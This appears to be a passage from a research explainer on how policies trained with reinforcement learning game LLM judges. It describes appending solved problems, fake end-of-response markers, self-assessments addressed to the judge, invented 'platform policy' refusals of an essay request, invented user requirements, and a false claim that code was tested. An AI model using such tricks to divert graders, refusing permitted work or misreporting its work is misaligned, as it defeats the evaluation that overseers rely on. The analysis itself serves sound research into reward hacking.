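# How trained models divert an AI grader with appended text, and how to prevent it

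## How one language model grades another during training

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of examples to copy. The model writes responses, another process scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the score the "reward" and the model being trained the "policy". In much of this work, a second language model now supplies the score. It reads the policy's response and writes a verdict, which a short program turns into a number. This second model is the judge, which papers also call a grader, a verifier or a generative reward model.

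A judge bases its verdict only on text, some of which the policy writes. The policy can therefore learn to add appended content, which is text that does nothing to answer the question but changes the verdict. A training run where this happens can show high rewards while the policy gets worse at its task.

### One training step

The company DeepSeek described one training loop in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each step, the training program draws 32 questions and the policy writes 16 responses to each, 512 in all. The 16 responses differ because the policy picks every token (a word or a piece of one) partly at random. DeepSeek used fixed rules to assign each response a reward, but a judge could be used instead. The program would then build 512 judge prompts, collect 512 verdicts and convert them to numbers. Once the responses have rewards, the program updates the policy's weights and starts the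 next step with new questions. DeepSeek's run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored responses. An error that a judge makes once in ten thousand responses would occur more than 500 times in a run of that length.

To turn rewards into an update, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an extra model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that model. It takes the average reward of the group, meaning all the responses sampled for the same prompt, as the expectation. For response *i* in a group of *G* responses with rewards *r*₁ to *r*<sub>G</sub>, the advantage is

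$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. The update makes the response's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. An advantage further from zero produces a stronger update.

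Suppose a judge scores 16 responses, 1 for Yes and 0 for No. If it accepts eight of them, each accepted response has an advantage of +1 and each rejected one −1. If it accepts only one, that response gets about +3.9 and the other fifteen get about −0.26 each. Rare successes are therefore reinforced most strongly, which is sensible when the success is real. But the formula uses only the judge's scores, whether or not they are right. On a hard question where every ordinary attempt fails, a single wrong response that the judge accepts gets the full +3.9.

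*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the spread of rewards within a group drives the update. If all the responses in a group get exactly the same score, none is above or below the average, and the group contributes nothing to the update, even if all of them are wrong. So once a policy gets every response to a prompt past the judge with the same trick, the rewards on that prompt no longer discourage the trick.

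Noise in the judge's scores enters training the same way. A judge can score the same response differently on two readings, and *Thomson* (2026), a recent training report, warns that the spread of rewards within a group mixes this variability with real differences between responses. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem worse because it removes the scale of the differences. A group of 7.0s and 7.1s yields the same advantages as a group with 0s and 9s in the same pattern.

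When each response has a single reward, GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage, regardless of which sentence earned the verdict. If a response contains a failed derivation followed by a paragraph that persuaded the judge, both become more likely. GRPO usually includes clipping, which limits how much the policy can gain from any one update, and a KL penalty, which discourages drift from a frozen reference copy of the model. The penalty is optional, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) left it out by default in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* because they saw no benefit from it.

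### Why a judge and not a program

Developers mostly use a program to check answers when a program can do so. When training the model described in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek required it to put its final answer to certain mathematics problems in a box, so that a rule could verify the answer, and ran test cases on its code. The company preferred rules wherever they would work because they are hard to manipulate.

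A rule can reject a correct answer because of its format. For example, a rule that checks for "14:30" will reject "half past two in the afternoon". *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives this as a reason for using a model to score responses against a reference answer (one known to be correct), since the model being trained then doesn't have to follow a strict format and fewer correct responses are rejected.

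Other tasks have no single correct answer for a rule to check against. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) says that verifiable rewards "only reach tasks with a checkable answer", and describes training a judge of helpfulness to overcome this limit. *Thomson* uses judges for open-ended qualities, such as the style of a report, and deterministic checks for everything else.

Judges are also used in mathematics, where answer keys don't cover every problem someone might want to train on. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained judges without using any known answers. A policy trained on the best judge's verdicts averaged 47.4% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained by checking final answers against the key.

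Grading with a learned model carries a known risk that the model being trained will exploit the grader, and developers hedge against it in different ways. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*, having seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. It used them for general requests, but added preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a model that predicts how software environments will respond to an agent, combines a judge's scores with a rule-based check at nine to one. It describes the rule as an anchor against exploitation, though a tenth of the weight is small for that purpose.

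### What judges read and write

The simplest arrangement gives the judge a reference answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this judge as a function that takes a question, a reference answer and a response, and returns YES or NO. The response gets a reward of 1 for YES and 0 for NO. The judge only has to decide whether the two answers agree, yet some judges accepted a bare colon as correct. Without a reference answer, the judge must work out for itself whether the answer is right or, for a short story, how good the story is.

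An outcome judge gives one verdict on the whole response, while a process reward model grades each step of a solution before giving a final verdict. Rahman and colleagues built both kinds from the same base model. One judge wrote only Yes or No, another first marked each step correct or incorrect, and a third also wrote out its reasons before each mark. In their basic set-up, the reward depended only on the final Yes or No. The step marks could influence that verdict only because a language model's next words depend on the ones it has already written. The researchers also tried a reward based 40% on the share of steps marked correct and 60% on the verdict.

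*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that assigns a reward at the end of every step, so different parts of one response can have different advantages. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller prove that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with one reward per response is equivalent to training with a kind of process reward model, so the two versions differ less than they seem to. Their result concerns how credit is spread over a response after the rewards are assigned, and it does not change what the judge reads.

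A judge can score one response at a time or compare two. Liu and colleagues tried both. Their scoring judge rated each response with a whole number from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, which is finer-grained than the single most likely score. Their comparing judge picked the better of two responses, and a response's reward was the share of its group that it beat. Comparison takes more computation, since eight responses need eight scores but form 28 pairs. Training with the comparing judge took roughly six times as long on the same hardware. Comparison also yields relative preferences rather than independent scores, which *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes as a complication for using it in training. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* combines the approaches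 by reading two responses, scoring each for helpfulness and ranking them.

For open-ended tasks, many developers now break up the verdict with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the particular request. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), this turns a fuzzy preference into a single number. In the method described in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge receives the request, the response and one criterion at a time, and answers True or False. The program then adds up the weights of the criteria the response met and divides by the sum of the positive weights. With criteria worth 3, 2 and 1, a response that meets the first and last scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67. The judge rereads the policy's whole response for each criterion, so a misleading passage could mislead it on any of them.

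### The judge's prompt

All these judges receive their material in much the same way. The training program fills in a template and sends the result to the judge as text. A minimal example for an arithmetic question might read as follows, with the policy's part in italics:

> You are grading answers to arithmetic questions. Read the question and the response. Write Yes if the response answers the question correctly and No if it does not. The question is: A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How many minutes does the journey take? The response is: *From 14:10 to 16:10 is 120 minutes. From 16:10 to 16:45 is 25 minutes. The journey takes 145 minutes.* Is the response correct, Yes or No?

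The right answer is 155, so the judge should write No. The italics mark the policy's response for the human reader, and the judge doesn't see them. It receives the developer's instructions, the question and the response as one sequence of tokens, and has to infer from the wording where each begins and ends. The developer fixed everything outside the italics in advance, but inside them the policy can write anything up to the length limit, such as a better calculation, a second question with its own answer, a remark that the response is correct, or a sentence that looks like part of the developer's instructions. The policies that Rahman and colleagues trained appended problems that nobody had set, along with their solutions.

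Real templates vary in how clearly they mark where the response starts and ends. Rahman and colleagues gave their outcome judge little more than the problem and the solution joined together, followed by a question asking whether the answer was correct. Liu and colleagues put one line before the response to mark its start and another after it to mark its end, and told the judge to treat everything between them as the response. This is clearer, but the marker lines are ordinary text, and a policy can learn to imitate them. A judge that compares two responses has two stretches of policy-written text in a single prompt.

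The policy can learn to exploit the template without seeing it. If the policy happens to produce a response that the judge wrongly accepts, GRPO makes similar responses more frequent.

### Reward hacking, and two meanings of "attention"

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers of the reward did not intend. It arises because designers cannot measure what they want, so they train on a stand-in, and Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, high scores typically go with real quality early in training, but further optimization leads the policy to produce kinds of text whose scores no longer track quality and depend mostly on superficial features. The survey also cites a stricter definition, by Skalse and colleagues, under which performance on the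 true objective must fall. A policy that pads its correct answers with praise could meet the first definition but not the stricter one. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

People who describe this fault often say that the added text draws the judge's attention away from the answer. In the everyday sense of "attention", this means that the judge's verdict is about the wrong text. When Rahman and colleagues write that their judge was "fooled into evaluating the appended problem", they mean that its Yes applied to that problem instead of the one the policy had been set.

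In the technical sense, attention is a mechanism in the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. As a transformer processes a token, each of its many attention heads computes a set of weights over the tokens it can see. The weights add up to one and determine how much information the head takes from each position. Rahman and colleagues did not measure these weights, and their finding does not depend on them. A judge might put heavy weight on appended content while classifying it as irrelevant. It might also put modest weight on the content and still change its verdict, because the information passes through many layers. To find out which text a verdict is about, a developer has to change the text and see whether the verdict changes.

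## Appended solved problems in mathematics training

The best-documented case of appended content is solution appending, which Rahman and colleagues found in the *ScalePRM* experiments. When nothing restricted the format of a response, their policies learned to attempt the assigned problem, then add an unrelated problem they could solve and solve that too. The judge accepted the whole response even if the attempt at the assigned problem had failed.

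### The runs without a format rule

The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. It followed instructions poorly, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on 113,000 problems with worked solutions in a fixed layout, which used one pair of tags for each step and another for the final answer. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 17,000 different problems. The policy wrote 16 responses to each problem, of up to 2,048 tokens each, which left plenty of room for a second problem after a short solution.

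The researchers fine-tuned the outcome judge and the two step-grading judges from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general model with twice as many parameters as the policy. To produce training examples without an answer key, they had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and kept a check that agreed with the majority on every step.

These judges were good at ordinary grading. ProcessBench is a collection of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first error, if there was one. The judge that marked each step scored 67.5 on it, and the judge that also explained its marks scored 65.7, against 61.9 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. (The score, called F1, is high only if a judge catches errors and also leaves correct solutions alone.)

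The judges' skill did not carry over to training. Both step-grading judges were giving the maximum reward of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, and the outcome judge's run collapsed suddenly at about step 400. Rahman and colleagues found that test accuracy fell to near zero with all three judges, both on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The MATH-500 result is the stronger evidence, because the policy solved about 79% of those problems before reinforcement learning but fewer than 10% of the AIME problems.

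An uninformative reward could in principle also damage a policy. The researchers tested this by setting each response's reward by coin flip, and test accuracy stayed at its starting level. So an uninformative reward is probably not enough to explain the collapse, at least for this policy.

Surprisingly, the outcome judge lasted longest. When the researchers enforced a rule against writing anything after the answer, the judge that explained its marks produced the best of the three policies, averaging 41.1% on the three tests, compared with 33.5% for the outcome judge's policy. Without the rule, the explaining judge was among the first to fail. This may be because a step-grading judge works through the response in order, so the last marks it writes before its verdict are those for the added exercise, which are all favourable, whereas the outcome judge writes no marks. The difference could also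 be luck, since the researchers show only one training curve per judge, and a policy that samples its responses at random might find the trick earlier or later in a second run. A developer who had stopped the outcome judge's run at step 300 would have had no warning of the later failure.

### The walking problem

Rahman and colleagues print one of the exploiting responses. The assigned problem comes from the 2024 AIME. Aya walks 9 kilometres each morning and spends *t* minutes in a coffee shop. Including the coffee stop, the outing takes 4 hours if she walks at *s* kilometres per hour and 2 hours and 24 minutes at *s* + 2. The model had to find how many minutes the outing takes, including the stop, at *s* + ½.

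The two outings give two equations, in hours:

$$\frac{9}{s} + \frac{t}{60} = 4, \qquad \frac{9}{s+2} + \frac{t}{60} = 2.4$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the coffee time and leaves 9/*s* − 9/(*s* + 2) = 1.6. This simplifies to *s*(*s* + 2) = 11.25, so *s* is 2.5. At that speed the walk takes 3.6 hours, which leaves 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, for coffee. At 3 kilometres per hour the walk takes 3 hours, so the answer, including coffee, is 204 minutes.

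The policy set up both equations correctly, subtracted them, found that *s* is 2.5, and gave 2.5 as its final answer. That is the right speed, but the question asked for a number of minutes. After the closing answer tag, the policy wrote, without a transition, an instruction to multiply −½ by a matrix with the entries −1 and 10. It multiplied each entry, put the correct result (½ and −5) in a box, and then did the same exercise again. The judge gave the response a score of 1.0.

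The researchers describe the repeat as further exploitation. They could be right, but language models also repeat themselves by accident, and one example isn't enough to tell whether the second copy raised the score.

### What the judge was grading

Rahman and colleagues interpret the judge's Yes as a verdict on the matrix exercise. This is a natural reading, and it explains why the policy added problems it could solve. But the researchers did not vary the text to test what the verdict depended on, and several other explanations also fit the facts.

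One possible explanation is that the judges give more weight to the end of a response than to the rest. The solutions in their training data came from a model instructed to put its answer on the last line. In tens of thousands of examples, then, the text just before the verdict was about the problem being graded, and a judge could learn to rely on that text without checking which problem it belonged to. This is close to the researchers' reading, but unlike theirs, it predicts that the exercise should stop working when it comes before the failed attempt.

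The judge may also have approved these responses simply because they were unfamiliar. A judge trained only on single problems with single solutions may give close to arbitrary verdicts on a response that contains two problems. Training the graded model would then favor whichever odd responses happened to get a Yes. If so, the matrix exercise would not need to be correct, or even be mathematics. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that some judges accepted a bare colon, which shows that a judge can approve a response with no second problem to confuse with the first.

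Length may also help appended exercises get a failed attempt past the judge, and the *ScalePRM* paper contains some evidence for this. In other runs, where the reward depended partly on the marks for individual steps, the policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. The solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at training step 270. Rahman and colleagues report that the judge struggled with such long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong. An appended exercise also makes a response longer and adds correct steps, so it might have the same effect on the judge.

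The walking example is also weaker evidence than it looks. Every step that the researchers print from the failed attempt is correct, and the policy's mistake was to stop too early and report the wrong quantity. A judge that grades step by step could mark every step correct and answer Yes even without the matrix exercise. To show that the exercise caused the reward, the researchers would have had to remove it and run the judge again. An attempt with a plain arithmetic error in the middle would have been a better example.

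The main finding still holds, since the policies learned to append problems and the rewards reached 1.0. The researchers' explanation, that the judge confused the two problems, is probably right for some of the responses and may be right for most. But the choice of defence depends on the cause. Telling the judge more firmly which problem to grade would help if it had confused the two, but would do little if unfamiliar or long responses in general led it to answer Yes.

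### Whether the policy could still solve the problems

Near-zero accuracy could mean that the policy could no longer do mathematics, or only that the scoring program read the wrong answer. Many programs that score mathematics tests look for a boxed answer, and if a response contains several, they may take the last. Suppose that the policy still solved 79% of MATH-500 but appended the matrix exercise to every response. A program that read the last box would find the exercise's answer, ½ and −5, every time and report an accuracy of zero, while one that read the first box would report 79%.

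Rahman and colleagues do not state how they extracted the answers, so the size of the real loss is unknown. The walking example is not enough to determine it, because both boxed answers are wrong and the policy did badly on that exam from the start.

We can expect some real loss of skill, because once an added exercise could earn the reward, training no longer favoured a good attempt at the original problem over a bad one, and the attempts could get worse. But GRPO limits the damage. When all 16 responses to a problem score 1.0, only the weak KL penalty still changes the policy. The two step-grading runs reached that point within 100 steps. The reported collapse seems likely to mix lost skill with misread answers, in proportions we can't determine from the published curves.

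A developer who sees the same pattern can easily check whether the policy still solves the original problem by rescoring the saved responses on the first boxed answer. If it does, the policy may only need to stop sooner. Otherwise, the developer needs to return to an earlier checkpoint.

### The same trick against a measure of confidence

Solution appending has also appeared in training with no judge at all. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which rewards a policy for confidence in its own text. At each position in a response, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary *V*. The method measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution *U*, which would make every token equally likely, and averages the result over the response:

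$$\text{self-certainty}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|} \sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

Here *q* is the question, *o* is the response and |*o*| is its length in tokens. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it is zero when the model gives every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as the model concentrates probability on a few tokens. The method depends on confident responses being correct more often than less confident ones.

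The formula needs a model to supply the probabilities. In one run the researchers used a frozen copy of the base model, and in the other they used the policy itself, so the scorer changed with every update. With the frozen scorer, the policy learned around the 100th update to raise its score by adding an already-solved problem to its answer. Responses became much longer and validation accuracy collapsed. The run with the updated scorer stayed stable.

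An appended exercise raises this reward because the score is an average over tokens. Suppose a hard solution takes 600 tokens at a self-certainty of 20, and a routine exercise takes 200 tokens at 30. The solution alone scores 20, adding the exercise raises the score to 22.5, and adding a second copy raises it to 24. The scorer doesn't check which problem was set, so the increase can't come from mistaking the exercise for the assigned problem. Since the same kind of text can earn a reward for different reasons, it is risky to infer the cause in the *ScalePRM* runs from how the responses look.

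*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that point to the same weakness in the average. As training on self-certainty continued, confidence became more uneven within each response. Rewarding only the most confident tenth of each response's tokens produced fast gains and then a substantial decline, while rewarding only the least confident tenth preserved more of the early improvement. An easy exercise adds many confident tokens but doesn't raise the confidence of the low-confidence tokens in the solution before it. The paper does not report appended problems, so its results are only indirect support.

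### Whether an updated scorer is safe

Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer along with the policy prevents this kind of exploitation. They don't test why, and the reason isn't obvious, because a routine exercise should look routine to the updated policy too.

An appendix to their own paper weakens the claim. When they applied Intuitor, with its updated scorer, to the larger Qwen2.5-7B, training went wrong from the start. The model solved the assigned problem and then went on to an unrelated one, and it did this more as training continued. Training ran smoothly after the researchers simplified the instructions, lowered the learning rate and sampled more responses per problem. They made all three changes together, so the result does not show which ones mattered.

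Longer runs by other groups had worse results. Rahman and colleagues trained a policy with Intuitor for comparison. Its reward rose throughout, but its test accuracy collapsed after about 150 steps, as the policy learned to write wrong answers confidently. The main runs of Zhao and colleagues lasted 58 updates for the smaller models and 117 for the larger ones. The two groups used different batch sizes, so their step counts are not directly comparable, but Zhao and colleagues' runs may have ended before accuracy began to fall. Lu and colleagues saw early gains and later decline on all three models they trained with Intuitor. On two of them, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, validation accuracy fell to zero while self-certainty kept rising.

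This looks like a general property of rewards that come from the policy's own signals. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rewards and found that accuracy rose and then fell with every one. The timing of the drop depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. Updating the scorer may block one trick, as it did in the comparison with the frozen copy, but that doesn't make the reward reliable.

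Most of these later failures did not involve appended problems, or at least the researchers do not mention any. Confidence rewards can even make responses shorter. On programming tasks, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer within 100 steps, because short responses earned higher certainty scores. Process reward models don't always lead to appending either. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), policies trained against two existing process reward models produced highly repetitive text, and their rewards rose while accuracy fell. A developer who checks only for a second problem will miss these failures.

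### Where the habit comes from

A policy can only be rewarded for text that it sometimes writes. For solution appending to take hold, it must occasionally finish one problem and begin another before any reward favours doing so. (How often it needs to happen is a question about predicting the fault.)

Training made the behaviour more common, but the reward did not create it. The best direct evidence is from Qwen2.5-7B, which Zhao and colleagues note went on to an unrelated problem "even before any updates". They may have seen the same behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B, because their instructions ask that model to stop immediately after the boxed answer. Their instructions for the 1.5B model contain no such request, and they don't explain the difference.

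Base models would naturally do this because they have learned only to continue text. Textbooks, worksheets and exam papers put one problem after another, so a new problem is a likely continuation when a solution ends. They also often treat a request as part of a document to extend. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) gives examples of base models that received a description of a student's difficulties and a request for a creative solution. Llama-3.1-8B replied with another question about the student, and Gemma-3-12B wrote a note about how a grader would award partial credit, as if it were completing an exam paper.

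There is also experimental evidence that training text controls when a model starts a new question. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) retrained the model Olmo-3-7B on edited data. First they replaced the word "okay" with "chicken" throughout. Then, in short question-and-answer documents, they replaced the label "Question:" at the start of a paragraph with "Okay,". After this second edit, the model treated "Okay" as the start of a question. When the researchers began its response with that word, it wrote a new question instead of solving the one it was given, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0.2%.

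In the same study, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning strengthens habits a model already has. Certain opening words led base models to reason carefully, and training on correct answers made those openings far more common. The probability of one opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and another rose from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. Given the same preceding text, the models' later word choices changed little. The habit was useful in these runs, but a mistaken reward could equally strengthen a harmful one.

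These findings suggest that base models learn from documents full of consecutive problems to keep writing after they finish an answer, and that a faulty reward then amplifies this habit. The first part is an inference, because the edited-data experiment concerned the start of a response, not what follows a finished answer, and none of these studies removed consecutive problems from the training data to see whether appending disappeared.

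This explanation fits the *ScalePRM* policy less well than it fits Qwen2.5-7B. Before reinforcement learning, that policy was fine-tuned on 113,000 solutions in a format built around a final answer, which should have taught it to stop there. Either some of the earlier tendency to append problems survived, or the policy rediscovered appending through random sampling. Rahman and colleagues do not report how often the fine-tuned policy added a second problem before its first update. Anyone planning a similar run can measure this first by sampling a few thousand responses and counting those that continue after the answer.

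## Invented rules, false endings and self-praise in open-ended tasks

In mathematics, a developer can catch a diverted judge by checking the policy's answers against a key, but essays and advice have no key. The usual substitute is a held-out checker, a more trusted measure used only for comparison and not to reward the policy. Liu and colleagues used a strong judge as the checker while training policies on general user requests. One policy, with only 8 billion parameters, learned to win the checker's approval with responses that refused the request.

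### A trusted judge and its imitators

The trusted judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scores, starting from Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The smaller judges provided all the rewards used to train the policies. The trusted judge then graded the trained policies' responses to 1,000 requests held out from training.

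Some of the smaller judges learned to give a score at once, and Liu and colleagues call these non-reasoning judges. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning along with its scores, a step known as distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning of their own, with a reward that compared the judge's score *ŝ* with gpt-oss-120b's score *s*:

$$r(s, \hat{s}) = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

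An exact match earned 1, a miss by three points earned 0.89, and an output without a valid score earned −1. This second stage mostly fixed formatting. Before it, 5 to 10% of the judges' outputs were unusable, for instance because they never stopped. Afterwards, fewer than 1% were unusable.

The policies started from three small chat models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Each trained for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours.

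Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9. gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same policies rose for a while and then fell steeply. With larger judges, these scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. The researchers also tried a KL penalty at four strengths, and none prevented the fall. They don't describe what these policies wrote, so it isn't known whether appended content contributed to these results.

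The runs with 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges looked much healthier, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that the Llama policy had learned to refuse the requests and justify the refusals with invented rules. Rewards had risen, and so had the scores from gpt-oss-120b, slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps and then quickly. A developer watching only these two curves would have concluded that the policy had made a breakthrough.

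Tests of the judges before training would not have predicted any of this. The table below shows how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of responses, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

| Judge that gave the rewards | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell while rewards rose |
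| 14B, score only, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Fell while rewards rose |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Fell while rewards rose |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Fell while rewards rose |
| 8B, distilled, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Fell while rewards rose |
| 8B, distilled, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below the judges with long reasoning |
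| 4B, distilled, long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a very high level |
| 8B, distilled, about 980 tokens of reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a very high level |

gpt-oss-120b ended up giving poor ratings to policies trained with the judge that agreed with it best. It rated policies trained with the 4B distilled judge favorably, even though that judge agreed with it less. Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning, gave high rewards early and led to little improvement.

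Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the trusted judge's reasoning is what makes a reasoning judge effective. Another possible explanation is that a distilled judge inherits the weak points in the trusted judge's reasoning, so a trick that works on the copy also works on the original. The judges trained without distillation reached similar agreement but may have reasoned differently, and tricks that worked on them failed on the trusted judge, gpt-oss-120b. If this explanation is right, a developer who trains a judge to imitate the held-out checker makes the checker less useful. The experiments don't test it directly, and it can't fully account for the outcome, because the policies that got past the trusted judge also got past a judge that had no part in training.

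### The refused essay

Liu and colleagues print one response in full, from the Llama policy after 1,100 steps with the 4B reasoning judge. The user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy answered in two sentences. It refused to write text of any kind, including 350-word essays, citing "platform policy", and offered to help with research or study tips.

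Below that, the policy wrote "end response" between dashes, followed by a bracketed sentence stating that the response had refused correctly, given a clear reason and offered alternatives. Under a new heading, it added some "context" claiming that the user had asked for something forbidden. It then made up the rule by turning the request into a list of prohibitions: no essays, no 350-word texts, no answers about which habits to change. For about a dozen more lines, it repeated that the request broke the rule and that the refusal was right.

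No such rule existed. The judge's prompt contained five instructions about how to grade, and none restricted what users could ask for. Yet gpt-oss-120b appears to have given the response a 9. Near the start of its recorded reasoning, it wrote, "The policy says that generating a 350-word essay is disallowed." From then on it treated the refusal as the correct answer and checked only whether the refusal was polite and clear.

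In the same record, when gpt-oss-120b quoted the response it was grading, it included only the two-sentence refusal and stopped at the false end marker. It seems to have treated everything after the marker as background from someone else. Its conclusion, that the output "correctly refused the request, gave a clear reason, and offered alternatives", is the policy's self-assessment with one or two words changed.

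A judge's written reasoning does not always show what caused its verdict, and nobody removed parts of this response one at a time to see which ones affected the score. Still, a judge that cites a nonexistent rule as its reason was most likely influenced by the text that introduced the rule. The researchers read about 100 of this policy's responses and found the same strategy throughout.

Marker lines in the judge's prompt showed where the response really ended, and the policy's false marker did not match them. The prompt also explicitly instructed the judge to check for text crafted to win a high score and to rate any response containing it as very poor. The judge considered this rule but wrote, "There's no adversarial content."

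The researchers had written these safeguards after seeing similar tricks in earlier trials. When the safeguards failed, they changed the prompt's format, wording and structure, described this particular pattern to the judge, and put rules into the higher-priority system message. None of these changes worked reliably, although OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b with prompt injection in mind. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the judge failed under each version, so some wordings may have helped a little.

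The policy probably settled on refusing because it is easy. A refusal makes few claims that a judge could fault, whereas an essay can be dull, wrong or too short. The same template also fits every request, since the policy only has to copy the user's nouns into the list of forbidden things. The judge was instructed to consider harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have made a rule against some kinds of request seem plausible.

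### Invented requirements in a comparison

The most striking evidence that the trick also works on other judges comes from Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with 250 creative writing requests and 500 hard prompts, mainly in software engineering and mathematics. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, compares each response with one from a baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for the hard prompts. The baseline has a score of 50 by definition. The scores below include the benchmark's adjustment for writing style.

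| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge that compares | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge that scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

An 8-billion-parameter model should score far below o3, which was among OpenAI's strongest models in 2025. The Nemotron model in the last row belongs to the same Llama 3.1 family as the 8-billion-parameter model and is almost nine times its size. Without the style adjustment, the policy trained with the comparing judge scored 99.2% and 97.2%, the best result in both categories.

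Llama reached this level, but the policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the starting models but did not investigate further. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge is safe just because training one policy against it exposed no weakness.

The policy trained with the comparing judge used a different strategy from the one that refused the essay. A benchmark user had asked for a Python script that takes a video file and saves a screenshot every 10 seconds. The policy wrote a short script and said it had been tested on a Mac, although the policy could not run code. Then it restated the user's request with added requirements. The answer had to have exactly two headings, "Answer only" and "Requirements", with particular words under the second, and end with the word "done". The script had to be exactly the one the policy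 had already written.

The policy then wrote an answer that met all these requirements and declared it complete. It repeated the invented request several more times and added dozens of lines announcing the end of the output, the file, the session or the conversation, including an instruction to the reader to stop reading.

The benchmark instructs GPT-4.1 to write its own answer to the user's request before judging the two responses, so that it has an independent standard. But GPT-4.1 had already received both responses, and its answer reproduced the policy's script under the policy's two headings, with "done" at the end. It then listed the invented requirements as the user's and checked each response against them.

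The rival, o3-mini, had written a script with explanations and usage instructions. GPT-4.1 marked this response down because it lacked the headings, used a different software library and did not end with "done". It found the policy's response significantly better and noted that "No extra information is included", which was true only of the neat copy inside the response, not of the response as a whole. The policy's script probably doesn't run, because it calls a "screenshot" function that its library, MoviePy, does not provide.

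Invented requirements are especially effective when a judge compares two responses. If the judge scores one response at a time, the requirements can only raise the score of the response that contains them. In a comparison, the judge also applies them to the rival, which fails every one, however good it is, because its author never saw them. Rewards in training came from the same kind of comparison, so a model gained as much by lowering the other responses' scores as by writing a better response.

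This may also explain the gap on the hard prompts. A refusal can beat a mediocre story if the judge grades as if a rule forbade the story, but it looks weak beside working code. The policy trained with the comparing judge made a real attempt at the script and then changed the conditions under which the judge assessed it. The two policies also had judges of different sizes, so the type of judge may not account for the whole difference.

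GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both date from 2025, and stronger judges may catch what they missed. But the policy that fooled them was far weaker than either judge.

### Self-praise and claims of compliance

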